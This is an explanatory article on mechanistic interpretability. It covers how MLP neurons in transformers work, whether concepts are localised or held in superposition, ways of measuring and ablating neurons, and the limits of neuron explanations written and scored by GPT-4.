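# Why individual MLP neurons in language models respond to generic text, and whether concepts sit in single neurons or across many

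## MLP neurons, their activations and two ways to represent a concept

An MLP neuron is one hidden unit in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 307,200 of these neurons, according to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), and Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, has 458,752. A neuron takes a single value, called its activation, on each piece of text, and after training this value is the only thing about the neuron that changes.

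Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what trained networks compute. One standard method is to run a model over a large body of text and collect the passages that activate a given neuron most strongly. These passages sometimes share a topic, but often they have nothing obvious in common. Some neurons are active on most of the text. *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of GPT-2 Small, lists several that fire on 81 to 88% of tokens. Such a neuron might respond to something nearly all text contains, like syntax. It might instead help represent many different concepts, or its activity might carry no information about the text.

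### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token's embedding. This vector has a few hundred entries in small models and ten thousand or more in large ones. It then passes through alternating attention and MLP layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while MLP layers work on each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement as a residual stream, which is a running sum, for each token, of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the sum and adds to it without overwriting anything, so a layer can remove something only by adding its negative. After the last layer, another matrix turns the sum into a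 score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, by the same paper's estimate, and one layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Write x for the stream at one token, after a normalisation step that keeps its length in range. Leaving out bias terms, the plain form of the layer, which GPT-2 and the Pythia models use, is

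h = GELU(W_in x)

output = W_out h

W_in has one row per neuron. Multiplying that row by x gives one number, which is large when x points in the row's direction. The layer then applies the nonlinearity GELU to each number separately: GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. GELU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and sends large negative ones to nearly zero, with a shallow dip in between that never goes below about −0.17. The results are the neurons' activations, the entries of h. W_out has one column per neuron, so the layer's output is a sum in which neuron i contributes its activation h_i times column i. That column is the neuron's fixed output vector, and the text affects only how much of it is added to the stream.

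### Gated neurons and their two poles

Newer models mostly use a gated form, SwiGLU. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) names PaLM, Llama and Qwen among the families that adopted it. The second line of the formula stays the same and the first becomes

h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), also known under the name SiLU, has much the same shape as GELU. Each neuron now has two vectors on the reading side, w_gate and w_in, and still one on the writing side, w_out. What it adds to the stream is

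Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

The second factor, w_in · x, has no nonlinearity applied to it, so it can be any positive or negative number. If w_gate · x is 3, the Swish factor is about 2.86. If w_in · x is 2, the activation is then 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector. If w_in · x is −2, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the same amount. A plain GELU neuron can't subtract this much, because its activation never falls far below zero. If w_gate · x is −3, the Swish factor is about −0.14, and a w_in · x of 2 gives an activation of only −0.28.

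Each sign of a neuron's activation is a pole. A gated neuron can respond to one kind of text at its positive pole and another at its negative pole, with opposite effects on the stream. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) counts poles when estimating how many neurons have one main job. Which pole is called positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

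The gate and the input can each be positive or negative, which gives four combinations that can matter separately. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the open model OLMo-7B over about 20 million tokens and recorded how often each neuron was in each combination. One example is a neuron in the last layer whose output vector lies close to the model's direction for the word "again". Its weights suggested that gate and input would usually have the same sign, but 67.7% of its activations had a positive gate and a negative input. On the strongest of those, the next word was usually an adverb like "meanwhile" or "instead". The behaviour involving "again" appeared when both were negative, which happened on 17.34% of tokens, for instance on "once" just before "again". The product of two negative numbers is positive, so the neuron pushes the model towards "again" in those cases. Gerstner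 and Schütze found no pattern when both were positive, the only combination that a tool listing just the largest positive activations would have shown.

### What a neuron reads and what it writes

A neuron's reading vectors determine which text makes it fire, and its output vector determines how its firing affects the rest of the computation. A list of top-activating passages is therefore evidence about what makes the neuron fire, but only indirect evidence about the effect of its firing.

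Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows how different a neuron can look when described by its inputs rather than its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it promotes the token "John" both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two topics look unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. The gate opens only on negative activations, so the neuron adds its output vector in reverse.

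A neuron's weights alone can reveal something about how its input relates to its output. In their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine similarity between w_in and w_out (1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite) for the neurons of 12 models. In all 12, the median was positive in the early and middle layers, where neurons tend to write more of what they read, and negative towards the end, where they tend to remove it. Other neurons write in a direction unrelated to either of their reading vectors, so we can infer very little about their output from their input.

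### Why single neurons are a natural unit

A layer's activations form a vector, and any direction in that vector space could represent a concept. Each axis of the space corresponds to a single neuron, and nothing so far explains why the axes should be more likely to represent concepts than other directions.

Individual entries of the residual stream have no special status. Layers read from the stream and write to it by matrix multiplication, so one could rotate the whole stream and build the opposite rotation into every matrix that touches it. The model would behave identically, but its coordinates would be entirely different.

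The same trick fails inside the MLP layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have values 1 and −1 before the nonlinearity, and use ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU that sets negative numbers to zero. The result is (1, 0). If we first rotate by 45 degrees, the point becomes (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). So the layer's output depends on the choice of axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a privileged basis and use the word "neuron" only for the axes of such a basis. They say that a privileged basis makes training more likely to line concepts up with neurons, but does not guarantee it.

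There is some evidence that the incentive has an effect. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested how well a single number could show whether a compound word such as "social security" was present. The best 50 neurons in a layer did better than the best 50 directions from a random set of axes, with the random result averaged over five such sets.

Some stream coordinates in real models reportedly take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary, so the theory about the stream needs a qualification. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They ruled out the normalisation step and rounding errors as causes, but still suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Models they trained with random rotations between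 the layers and the stream performed just as well, so the unusually large coordinates seem to be a by-product of training that the model doesn't need.

### One neuron per concept, or a pattern over many

A layer with four neurons could represent four concepts by using a separate neuron for each concept, or by using a pattern of activations across all four neurons for each concept.

| Concept present | Neurons 1 to 4, localised | Neurons 1 to 4, distributed |
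|---|---|---|
| France | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| Python code | 0, 1, 0, 0 | ½, ½, −½, −½ |
| Past tense | 0, 0, 1, 0 | ½, −½, ½, −½ |
| Sarcasm | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ½, −½, −½, ½ |

The first scheme is a localised representation, in which one neuron or very few carry a concept. The second is a distributed representation, in which a concept is a pattern over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other concepts. A later layer can read a concept from the distributed scheme with a single weight vector, by multiplying the four activations by the concept's pattern and adding the products. On text about France, this gives 1 for the France pattern and 0 for the other three. Both schemes therefore hold the same information and are equally easy for the model to use.

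The two schemes look very different to someone watching a single neuron. In the distributed scheme, neuron 1 takes the value ½ for each of the four concepts. Its top passages would be a jumble of travel writing, code, narrative and jokes, and nobody could tell from neuron 1 alone which concept was present. Its activity isn't noise, but it doesn't reflect anything the four kinds of text have in common either. Setting neuron 3 to zero in the localised scheme removes past tense and leaves the other concepts intact. In the distributed scheme, it makes whichever concept is present read 0.75 instead of 1, and each of the other three read 0.25 or −0.25 instead of 0.

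A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and monosemantic if it is active if and only if one particular concept is present. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* contrasts a neuron for knives, forks and spoons, which are clearly related, with one for dice and poetry, but acknowledges that the line between such cases is subjective. A concept can be localised in a single neuron even if that neuron is polysemantic. The same paper gives a hypothetical example of 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, with no feature on more than one neuron. The model can resolve the ambiguity because it already represents which kind of text it is processing. When a concept is distributed, it may be spread over anything from two to five neurons up to a whole layer. The four-concept example has as many neurons as concepts, so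 a fifth concept could not have a pattern at right angles to the other four. Storing it anyway, with some overlap, is called superposition.

Both ideas are older than language models. In neuroscience, the localised extreme is called a "grandmother cell", a term Jerry Lettvin coined around 1969 for an imagined brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Paul Smolensky's 1986 work for the point that concepts need not line up with individual units. Smolensky's work was part of the connectionist movement, which modelled thought with networks of simple units.

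### Measures and interventions

A neuron's firing rate is the share of tokens on which its activation passes some threshold. For example, a neuron might have activations of 0.05, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.06, 4.0, 0.15, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.08 on ten tokens. If any positive value counts as firing, which is the definition Feldhus and Kopf give, the rate is 80%. With a threshold of 0.1 it is 50%, and with a threshold of 1 it is 10%. The same neuron therefore looks broadly active or highly selective depending on the threshold the researcher picks. Counting only positive values also ignores all of a gated neuron's negative activations.

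Some researchers set the cutoff by percentile instead. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. That is a reason to concentrate on strong activations. But a cutoff at fixed percentiles of each neuron's own activations gives every neuron the same firing rate, so it can't identify the broadly active ones. Weak activations can also be meaningful, as suggested by the "again" neuron, whose Swish factor never exceeds 0.28 in magnitude when its gate is closed. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single function depends on the threshold for weak activations.

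Activations alone don't show that a neuron matters to the output, so researchers use ablation, which replaces an activation and measures what changes. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with the neuron's average over some dataset. The choice matters most for neurons that are always active. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on every token, mean ablation changes nothing, but zero ablation removes twice the neuron's output vector from the residual stream at every token, which could do serious damage if later layers rely on that constant. Mean ablation tests whether the neuron's variation matters, while zero ablation tests whether its presence matters but can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

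Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects with an attribution score. They choose a number m to explain, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents". The simplest score multiplies the gradient of m with respect to the neuron's activation (how fast m changes as the activation changes) by the difference between the activation and a baseline. The baseline may be zero or the neuron's activation on a contrasting input, here "The parent". If a neuron has the same activation on both inputs, its score is zero when the contrasting input is the baseline, but it can be very high when the baseline is zero.

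High-scoring neurons are candidates for a circuit, a small set of components and their connections that accounts for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues test a circuit's faithfulness by mean-ablating everything outside it. Faithfulness is 1 if m has the same value as in the intact model, and 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with every candidate component ablated. To test completeness, they ablate the circuit and keep the rest. For a good circuit, the score is then near 0, because the remaining components can't produce the behaviour without it.

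Circuits can also be built from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder multiplies the vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinearity that leaves most features at zero. Its decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining features to rebuild the vector. If concepts are distributed over neurons, researchers hope that each feature will recover the pattern for one concept. The rebuilt vector is only approximate, so any explanation in terms of SAE features leaves an uninterpreted error term.

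The last measure, KL divergence, compares a model's predictions before and after an intervention. If P is the original probability distribution over next tokens and Q is the new one, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q). It is zero when the two are equal and grows as Q assigns less probability to tokens to which P gave high probability. For example, if ablation lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.6 and we group all other tokens together, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. "Paris" is still the top prediction, so a test that compared only top predictions would miss this change.

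## Why a neuron might respond to almost any text

You can tell little about a neuron's function from the fact that it fires on 80% of tokens. There are at least six possible explanations, and several can be true of the same neuron. They make different predictions about its activation and the effect of ablating it.

### Six explanations and their predictions

A neuron might do structural processing, tracking something that nearly all text contains, such as a token's position or the end of a clause. A part of a model can be active almost constantly and still have a specific job, as an example from an attention layer shows. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces and estimated which ones the model needs on each token. They estimated that it needed two of the layer's pieces on 96.7% and 99.8%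 of tokens. One is from the layer's query matrix and the other is from its key matrix, which jointly determine where attention goes, and together the two pieces direct attention to the tokens just before the current one. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed pieces of the query matrix one at a time, only removing the almost constantly active one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

The activity might instead be uninformative. A neuron could have nearly the same activation on every token, which makes it a fixed offset, or it could have weak, random-looking activations that don't affect later layers.

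Under superposition, a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, and each neuron is part of the patterns for many unrelated concepts, so it fires whenever any of them is present. Cammarata's alternative to superposition is that a neuron could respond to many topics because it has one main function from which related ones developed.

Broad tuning is also a distributed representation, but it can occur with only one concept and even when neurons are plentiful. Suppose eight neurons represent the time of year as an angle on a circle. Each has a preferred date, and its activation is the cosine of the angle between that date and the actual one, or zero if the cosine is negative. Every neuron then fires on half of all dates. The eight activations together determine the date exactly, though any one of them gives only a rough idea of it. If neurons represent a property that every text has in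 this way, such as its degree of formality, each neuron will fire on a large share of all text.

Some neurons may regulate the output as a whole, for instance by changing the model's confidence in its next token. A neuron may also appear to respond to almost any text only because the researcher chose a low activation threshold or a narrow dataset.

| Explanation | How the activation varies | Effect of mean-ablating the neuron | Evidence against it |
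|---|---|---|---|
| Structural processing | With position, syntax or another property of all text | Worse predictions on many kinds of text | No such property predicts the activation |
| Uninformative response | Hardly at all, or with no relation to the text | Almost none | Mean ablation does clear damage |
| Superposition | Rises when any of many unrelated concepts appears | A small loss on each of those concepts | The layer has fewer concepts than neurons |
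| Broad tuning | Gradually, with one underlying quantity | A less exact value for that quantity | Unrelated concepts each set it off |
| Regulation of the output | With how predictable the next token is | Different confidence, mostly the same top token | The effect is confined to a few tokens |
| Threshold or dataset | The firing rate changes sharply with either choice | Depends on the neuron | The rate is stable across choices |

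The ablation column can't always show which explanation is right. If a neuron holds a small part of each of hundreds of concepts, ablating it may do so little damage to each concept that the neuron looks uninformative. Ablating a whole group of neurons would better distinguish the two explanations.

### How many rare concepts it takes

Superposition is usually an account of rare concepts, so it may seem unable to explain a neuron that fires most of the time. But rare concepts add up. Suppose a neuron fires whenever at least one of 200 concepts is present, each concept is present on 0.5% of tokens, and they occur independently. The chance that a given concept is absent is 0.995, so the neuron's firing rate is

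1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

A neuron that fires whenever any of about 200 independent concepts is present would fire on about 63% of tokens, even if each concept appears on only 0.5% of them. The GPT-2 Small neurons that fire on 81 to 88% of tokens would need roughly 330 to 420 such concepts.

The result depends heavily on the concepts being independent. Concepts related to programming, for example, tend to appear together. The rate would be only 9.5% if the 200 concepts came in 20 bundles of ten that always appeared together, and 100% if no two ever appeared on the same token.

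Independent concepts would also overlap often. With 200 of them, 42% of the tokens on which the neuron fires would contain two or more. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Five independent concepts, each present on 0.5% of tokens, would overlap on 1% of the tokens where the neuron fires, but that neuron would fire on only about 2.5% of all tokens. This comparison is loose because a neuron can fire without contributing much to the output. Still, independent rare concepts don't seem to be a good general explanation for broad firing. Concepts that rarely occur together remain a possibility, and training may favor putting them on the same neuron because they seldom interfere with each other.

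### The constant part and the varying part

What a neuron adds to the residual stream, its activation a(x) on input x times its output vector w, has two parts:

a(x)w = mean(a)w + (a(x) − mean(a))w

A neuron's activation is the sum of its mean and its deviation from that mean. The mean is the same on every token. The deviation averages to zero and carries all the neuron's information about the text. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

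Two hypothetical neurons each have a mean activation of 4 over four tokens. On the second token, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and each unit of either neuron's activation raises the logit of "Paris" by 0.5 relative to all other tokens combined.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the four tokens | 3.9, 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 | 0, 8, 1, 7 |
| Probability of "Paris" after zero ablation | 0.54 | 0.14 |
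| Probability of "Paris" after mean ablation | 0.895 | 0.55 |
| KL divergence after zero ablation | 0.31 | 1.45 |
| KL divergence after mean ablation | 0.0001 | 0.29 |

Zero ablation removes neuron A's entire contribution to the logit, 4.1 × 0.5 = 2.05, and leaves the model barely better than even on "Paris". Mean ablation lowers the logit by only 0.05. One could delete neuron A and add 4w to the layer's output as a fixed bias, and the model would behave almost identically. The model needs the constant, but the neuron's activation carries almost no information about the text. Neuron B's activation, by contrast, depends on the token, and both ablations harm the prediction.

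The split between the constant and varying parts also depends on the dataset. If a neuron has an activation of 4 on all English prose and 0 on all Python code, its contribution is constant in a dataset of English prose. In an even mixture of the two, the mean is 2 and the varying part is +2 on English and −2 on Python. A neuron that carries useful information can therefore look like a fixed offset if the researcher uses only one kind of text.

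### Thresholds and datasets

Researchers can avoid choosing an arbitrary activation threshold by measuring how many neurons a model can do without. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most strongly activated neurons on each token and set the rest to zero, which in one setting raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss and measured the share of neurons that 23 open models had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share was 37.9% in the smallest model and 21.5% in the largest.

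If a model keeps 21.5% of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is kept on 21.5% of tokens. This makes it hard to dismiss broad activity as weak activations just above a low threshold. But the method sets neurons to zero, so a neuron with a large constant activation, like neuron A, would be kept on every token, and a high share therefore doesn't show that all the activity carries information.

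The choice of text can also make neurons look more selective than they are. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. inneratom-ai found that neurons in experts looked unusually selective, with their strongest activations on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sent them. In two of the models, sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, made neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity there came from the sorting. inneratom-ai didn't run this check on the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues used, and that model's router depends much less on which token it receives.

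### What the toy models of superposition show

The best-known argument for superposition comes from very small networks in which the concepts are known in advance. Elhage and colleagues generated lists of n numbers, called features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then reconstruct it:

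h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on features the researchers designated as important. One experiment used 20 features and five hidden dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU never stored extra features, however rare they were.

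The smallest case, with two features and one hidden dimension, shows why rarity matters. The network can give the dimension to one feature and ignore the other, or store one as a positive number and the other as a negative number, with W = [1, −1]. If only the first feature is present, at 0.8, the hidden value h is 0.8 and the outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which is exactly right. If only the second is present, at 0.6, h is −0.6 and the reconstruction is also exact. If both are present, h is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the outputs are 0.2 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.6.

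If the two features are equally important and each is present independently with probability p, sharing the dimension causes an error only when both are present, and the expected squared error is p²/3. Giving the dimension to one feature and always guessing the average for the other has an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. The error from sharing is about 100 times smaller at p = 0.01, equal at p = 4/7, and nearly three times larger at p = 0.9. When Elhage and colleagues varied rarity and importance in trained networks, they also found that the networks switched sharply between ignoring the extra feature, sharing the dimension and giving the extra feature its own dimension.

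Something similar may happen in real language models. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some of the pieces they extracted took part in one computation when their input was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. They added a training penalty meant to split such pieces.

It's less clear how the toy result applies to MLP neurons. The model applies no nonlinearity to the short list h, so in this respect h resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. The ReLU comes afterwards and removes the interference. Elhage and colleagues also trained a model that computed absolute values while its features were in superposition, which is closer to what an MLP layer does, but they describe this as a limited case.

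### Linsefors's argument against superposition in neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream has this kind of compression but MLP neurons do not. The claim covers well-trained models close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need compression. Linsefors gives four reasons: superposition everywhere would cause too much interference; the residual stream needs compression much more; correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile; and a recent decomposition found fewer components than neurons in MLP layers.

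The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied illustrates the difference in need. It has four layers of 3,072 neurons, and all 12,288 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions. At most 768 output vectors can be at right angles to one another, so the rest must overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even with a perfect list of features, the connections between features would interfere because they all pass through the stream. But they also describe neurons as polysemantic, so agreement about the stream doesn't settle the question about neurons.

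The argument from interference depends on how many concepts are present at once. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so if k other concepts are present, the noise in reading any one concept is about √(k/d). With 20 concepts in a 768-dimensional stream, the noise is 0.16, compared with a reading of 1 for a concept that is present. If any reading above 0.5 counts as present, about 10 out of 10,000 absent concepts will be wrongly counted. Storing the same concepts as overlapping patterns over 3,072 neurons adds more noise and raises the number of errors to about 28. With nine concepts present, the number is below one in both cases.

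Bushnaq and colleagues found that their model used an average of about nine pieces per weight matrix on a token (205 pieces over 24 matrices). By this rough estimate, the model could tolerate some superposition in its neurons. But the estimate assumes that directions are random and covers only one layer, and errors could build up over many layers.

Error correction seems to support Linsefors's view. In the toy models, a slightly negative bias followed by a ReLU removes small amounts of interference, but each feature has its own ReLU. An MLP layer that removed interference from every concept this way would need one neuron per concept, so superposition would no longer save any neurons.

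The evidence for computation in superposition is also weaker than it once seemed. One toy model appeared to compute 100 separate functions with only 50 neurons, and it did better than a network that handled only 50 of them. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it. This removes one example of computation in superposition but doesn't rule it out in real MLP layers.

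The fourth reason comes from the most direct test, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Linsefors co-authored. The method splits each weight matrix into pieces, each with one reading direction and one writing direction. Training aims for only a few pieces to matter on any token, and for the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is removed. Of the 38,912 pieces available, only 9,972 ended up in use across the attention and MLP layers, compared with 12,288 MLP neurons. The second layer used 848 pieces, 386 of them in attention, which leaves 462 for two MLP matrices that serve 3,072 neurons. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use, under a slightly different definition, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. A shortage of available pieces therefore doesn't explain the low count.

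A bigger problem is that the method may be biased against superposition. During training, an adversarial search looks for the most damaging set of supposedly unimportant pieces to remove. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add noise of 0.01, half positive and half negative. Normally the noise mostly cancels. If the search removes only the circuits with negative noise, the other 500 add up to 5, which could easily change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, a completely strict test would rule out valid decompositions of circuits in superposition. They limit the effect by not letting the search tailor its removals to individual passages, but it's unclear how much bias remains.

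The decomposition is also incomplete. Random partial removal of the unimportant pieces raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. The missing parts could include rare concepts, which are the most likely to be in superposition. And if the second layer needs only 462 pieces, it may have neurons to spare, so Linsefors's claim about models near full capacity wouldn't apply to it. The count is evidence for her position, but I wouldn't generalise from one 67-million-parameter model to much larger ones.

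Even a correct low count wouldn't mean that each neuron has only one function, because a piece can read from or write to many neurons and a neuron can belong to many pieces.

Linsefors also addresses the objection that language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. Storage capacity depends on the number of weights, which is far larger. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for building an MLP that stores a chosen set of facts without training. To store F facts, the MLP needs a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is the theoretical optimum. One MLP layer in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has about 4.7 million weights (2 × 768 × 3,072). If the constant of proportionality were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, the layer could hold 262,144 facts, or about 85 per neuron.

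Distinguishing many facts also doesn't require a separate, almost perpendicular direction for each. Ten neurons that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible joint states. If every state stood for a different fact, each neuron would be on for half of the facts, and its top passages would look like a random selection.

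## Judging neurons by the text that activates them

The idea that many neurons respond to generic or unrelated text comes mostly from people reading the passages that activate each neuron most strongly. Their findings depend heavily on the corpus and on whether they also read passages that activate the neuron less strongly.

### One unit on several datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the choice of corpus can change what a neuron seems to respond to. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and they looked at which sentences gave number 221 its highest values. Among questions from the website Quora, these were questions about what a song means. Among passages from Wikipedia, they were sentences about past events that opened with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences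 included several in which a character takes something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear role for number 221, but the other two would have contradicted it.

The researchers then gave annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how the sentences were chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a unit, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets made up of the sentences that scored highest along a random direction. Across four datasets, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

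Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest out in any direction therefore tend to be close together and resemble each other, whether or not the direction means anything. The annotators also contributed, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

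Some units did have a consistent relation to the text. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often each token appeared in each band. For 1.6% of unit-token pairs, the token's frequency rose steadily across the bands in all four datasets or fell steadily in all four, which would almost never happen by chance. The tokens with the most such relations were common words like "can", "is" and "are". Structural processing would produce just this kind of relation, but a reader looking for a shared topic in ten sentences would probably miss it.

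These units are coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer outputs, not MLP neurons. They are much like entries of the residual stream, so we have little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. The comparison with random directions is therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons, though the warning about relying on one dataset still applies to them.

### Explanations written and scored by GPT-4

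Nobody can read passages for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the job to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They applied a three-step procedure to every neuron of GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
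2. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, reads only the explanation and some new passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations over all the tokens together. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 if they are unrelated to it.

Half of the passages used for scoring were top-activating and half were random. Neurons tend to fire rarely, so a purely random sample might contain too few activations to test an explanation (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*).

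The average score was only 0.15. For 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, the explanation accounted for more than half of the variance in the activations (a correlation above about 0.7). Scores were lower in later layers and much lower in larger models.

The other 98% of neurons may still respond to particular concepts. OpenAI's announcement of the work said that a neuron might score low because it responds to many distinct concepts, or to a single one that people have no word for. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than humans did. The procedure can't distinguish between these causes, because a low score shows only that one short sentence from GPT-4 failed to predict the neuron's activations.

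Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. Starting from a random direction in layer 10, they alternated between writing an explanation for it and adjusting the direction to fit the explanation better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This fits the idea that concepts are distributed over neurons, but the comparison favors the directions because the search adjusted them to raise their scores and left the neurons unchanged. The result shows that some directions are easy to explain, but not whether the model uses them.

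The correlation measures only how well an explanation predicts the neuron's activity. Bills and colleagues had a second score that measures how well it preserves the neuron's effect on the output:

score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

Here D(simulated) is how much the model's predictions change when the simulator's activations replace the true ones, and D(mean) is how much they change under mean ablation. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. An explanation scores 1 if the replacement changes nothing and 0 if it changes the predictions as much as mean ablation does. Because this score took a lot of computation, the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

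### High scores with inaccurate explanations

Even the best explanations were unreliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 generate words that fit each explanation and put them into sentences, and separately collected text on which the neuron fired. On average, an explanation covered only half of the text that made its neuron fire, and the neuron fired on 64% of the words that fit the explanation. For example, a neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

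Huang and colleagues show how such an explanation can still score highly. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

They counted any positive activation as firing, so some of the uncovered text may have activated the neuron only weakly. GPT-4 had mostly seen strong activations because the scores fell when it also received weaker ones, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reanalyses the same data.

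Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the output in the way the explanations implied. For a neuron that supposedly responds to years, they ran the model on a prompt like "The year after 2023 is", swapped in the neuron's activation from a prompt with a different year, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons affected the output this way. The result counts against the idea that a single neuron holds the concept, but the neuron could still be one of many that hold it together.

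Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a rule using only the order of the passages in OpenAI's files scored higher on average than GPT-4's simulator, which worked from the explanations. The files list the five top-activating passages before the random ones. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, the rule averaged 0.227 and the simulator averaged 0.160. Chen chose the rule after looking at the data, and doesn't show that better explanations failed to score higher than worse ones. But a score of around 0.2 isn't evidence that anyone has understood a neuron.

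### A one-layer model, read at every level of activation

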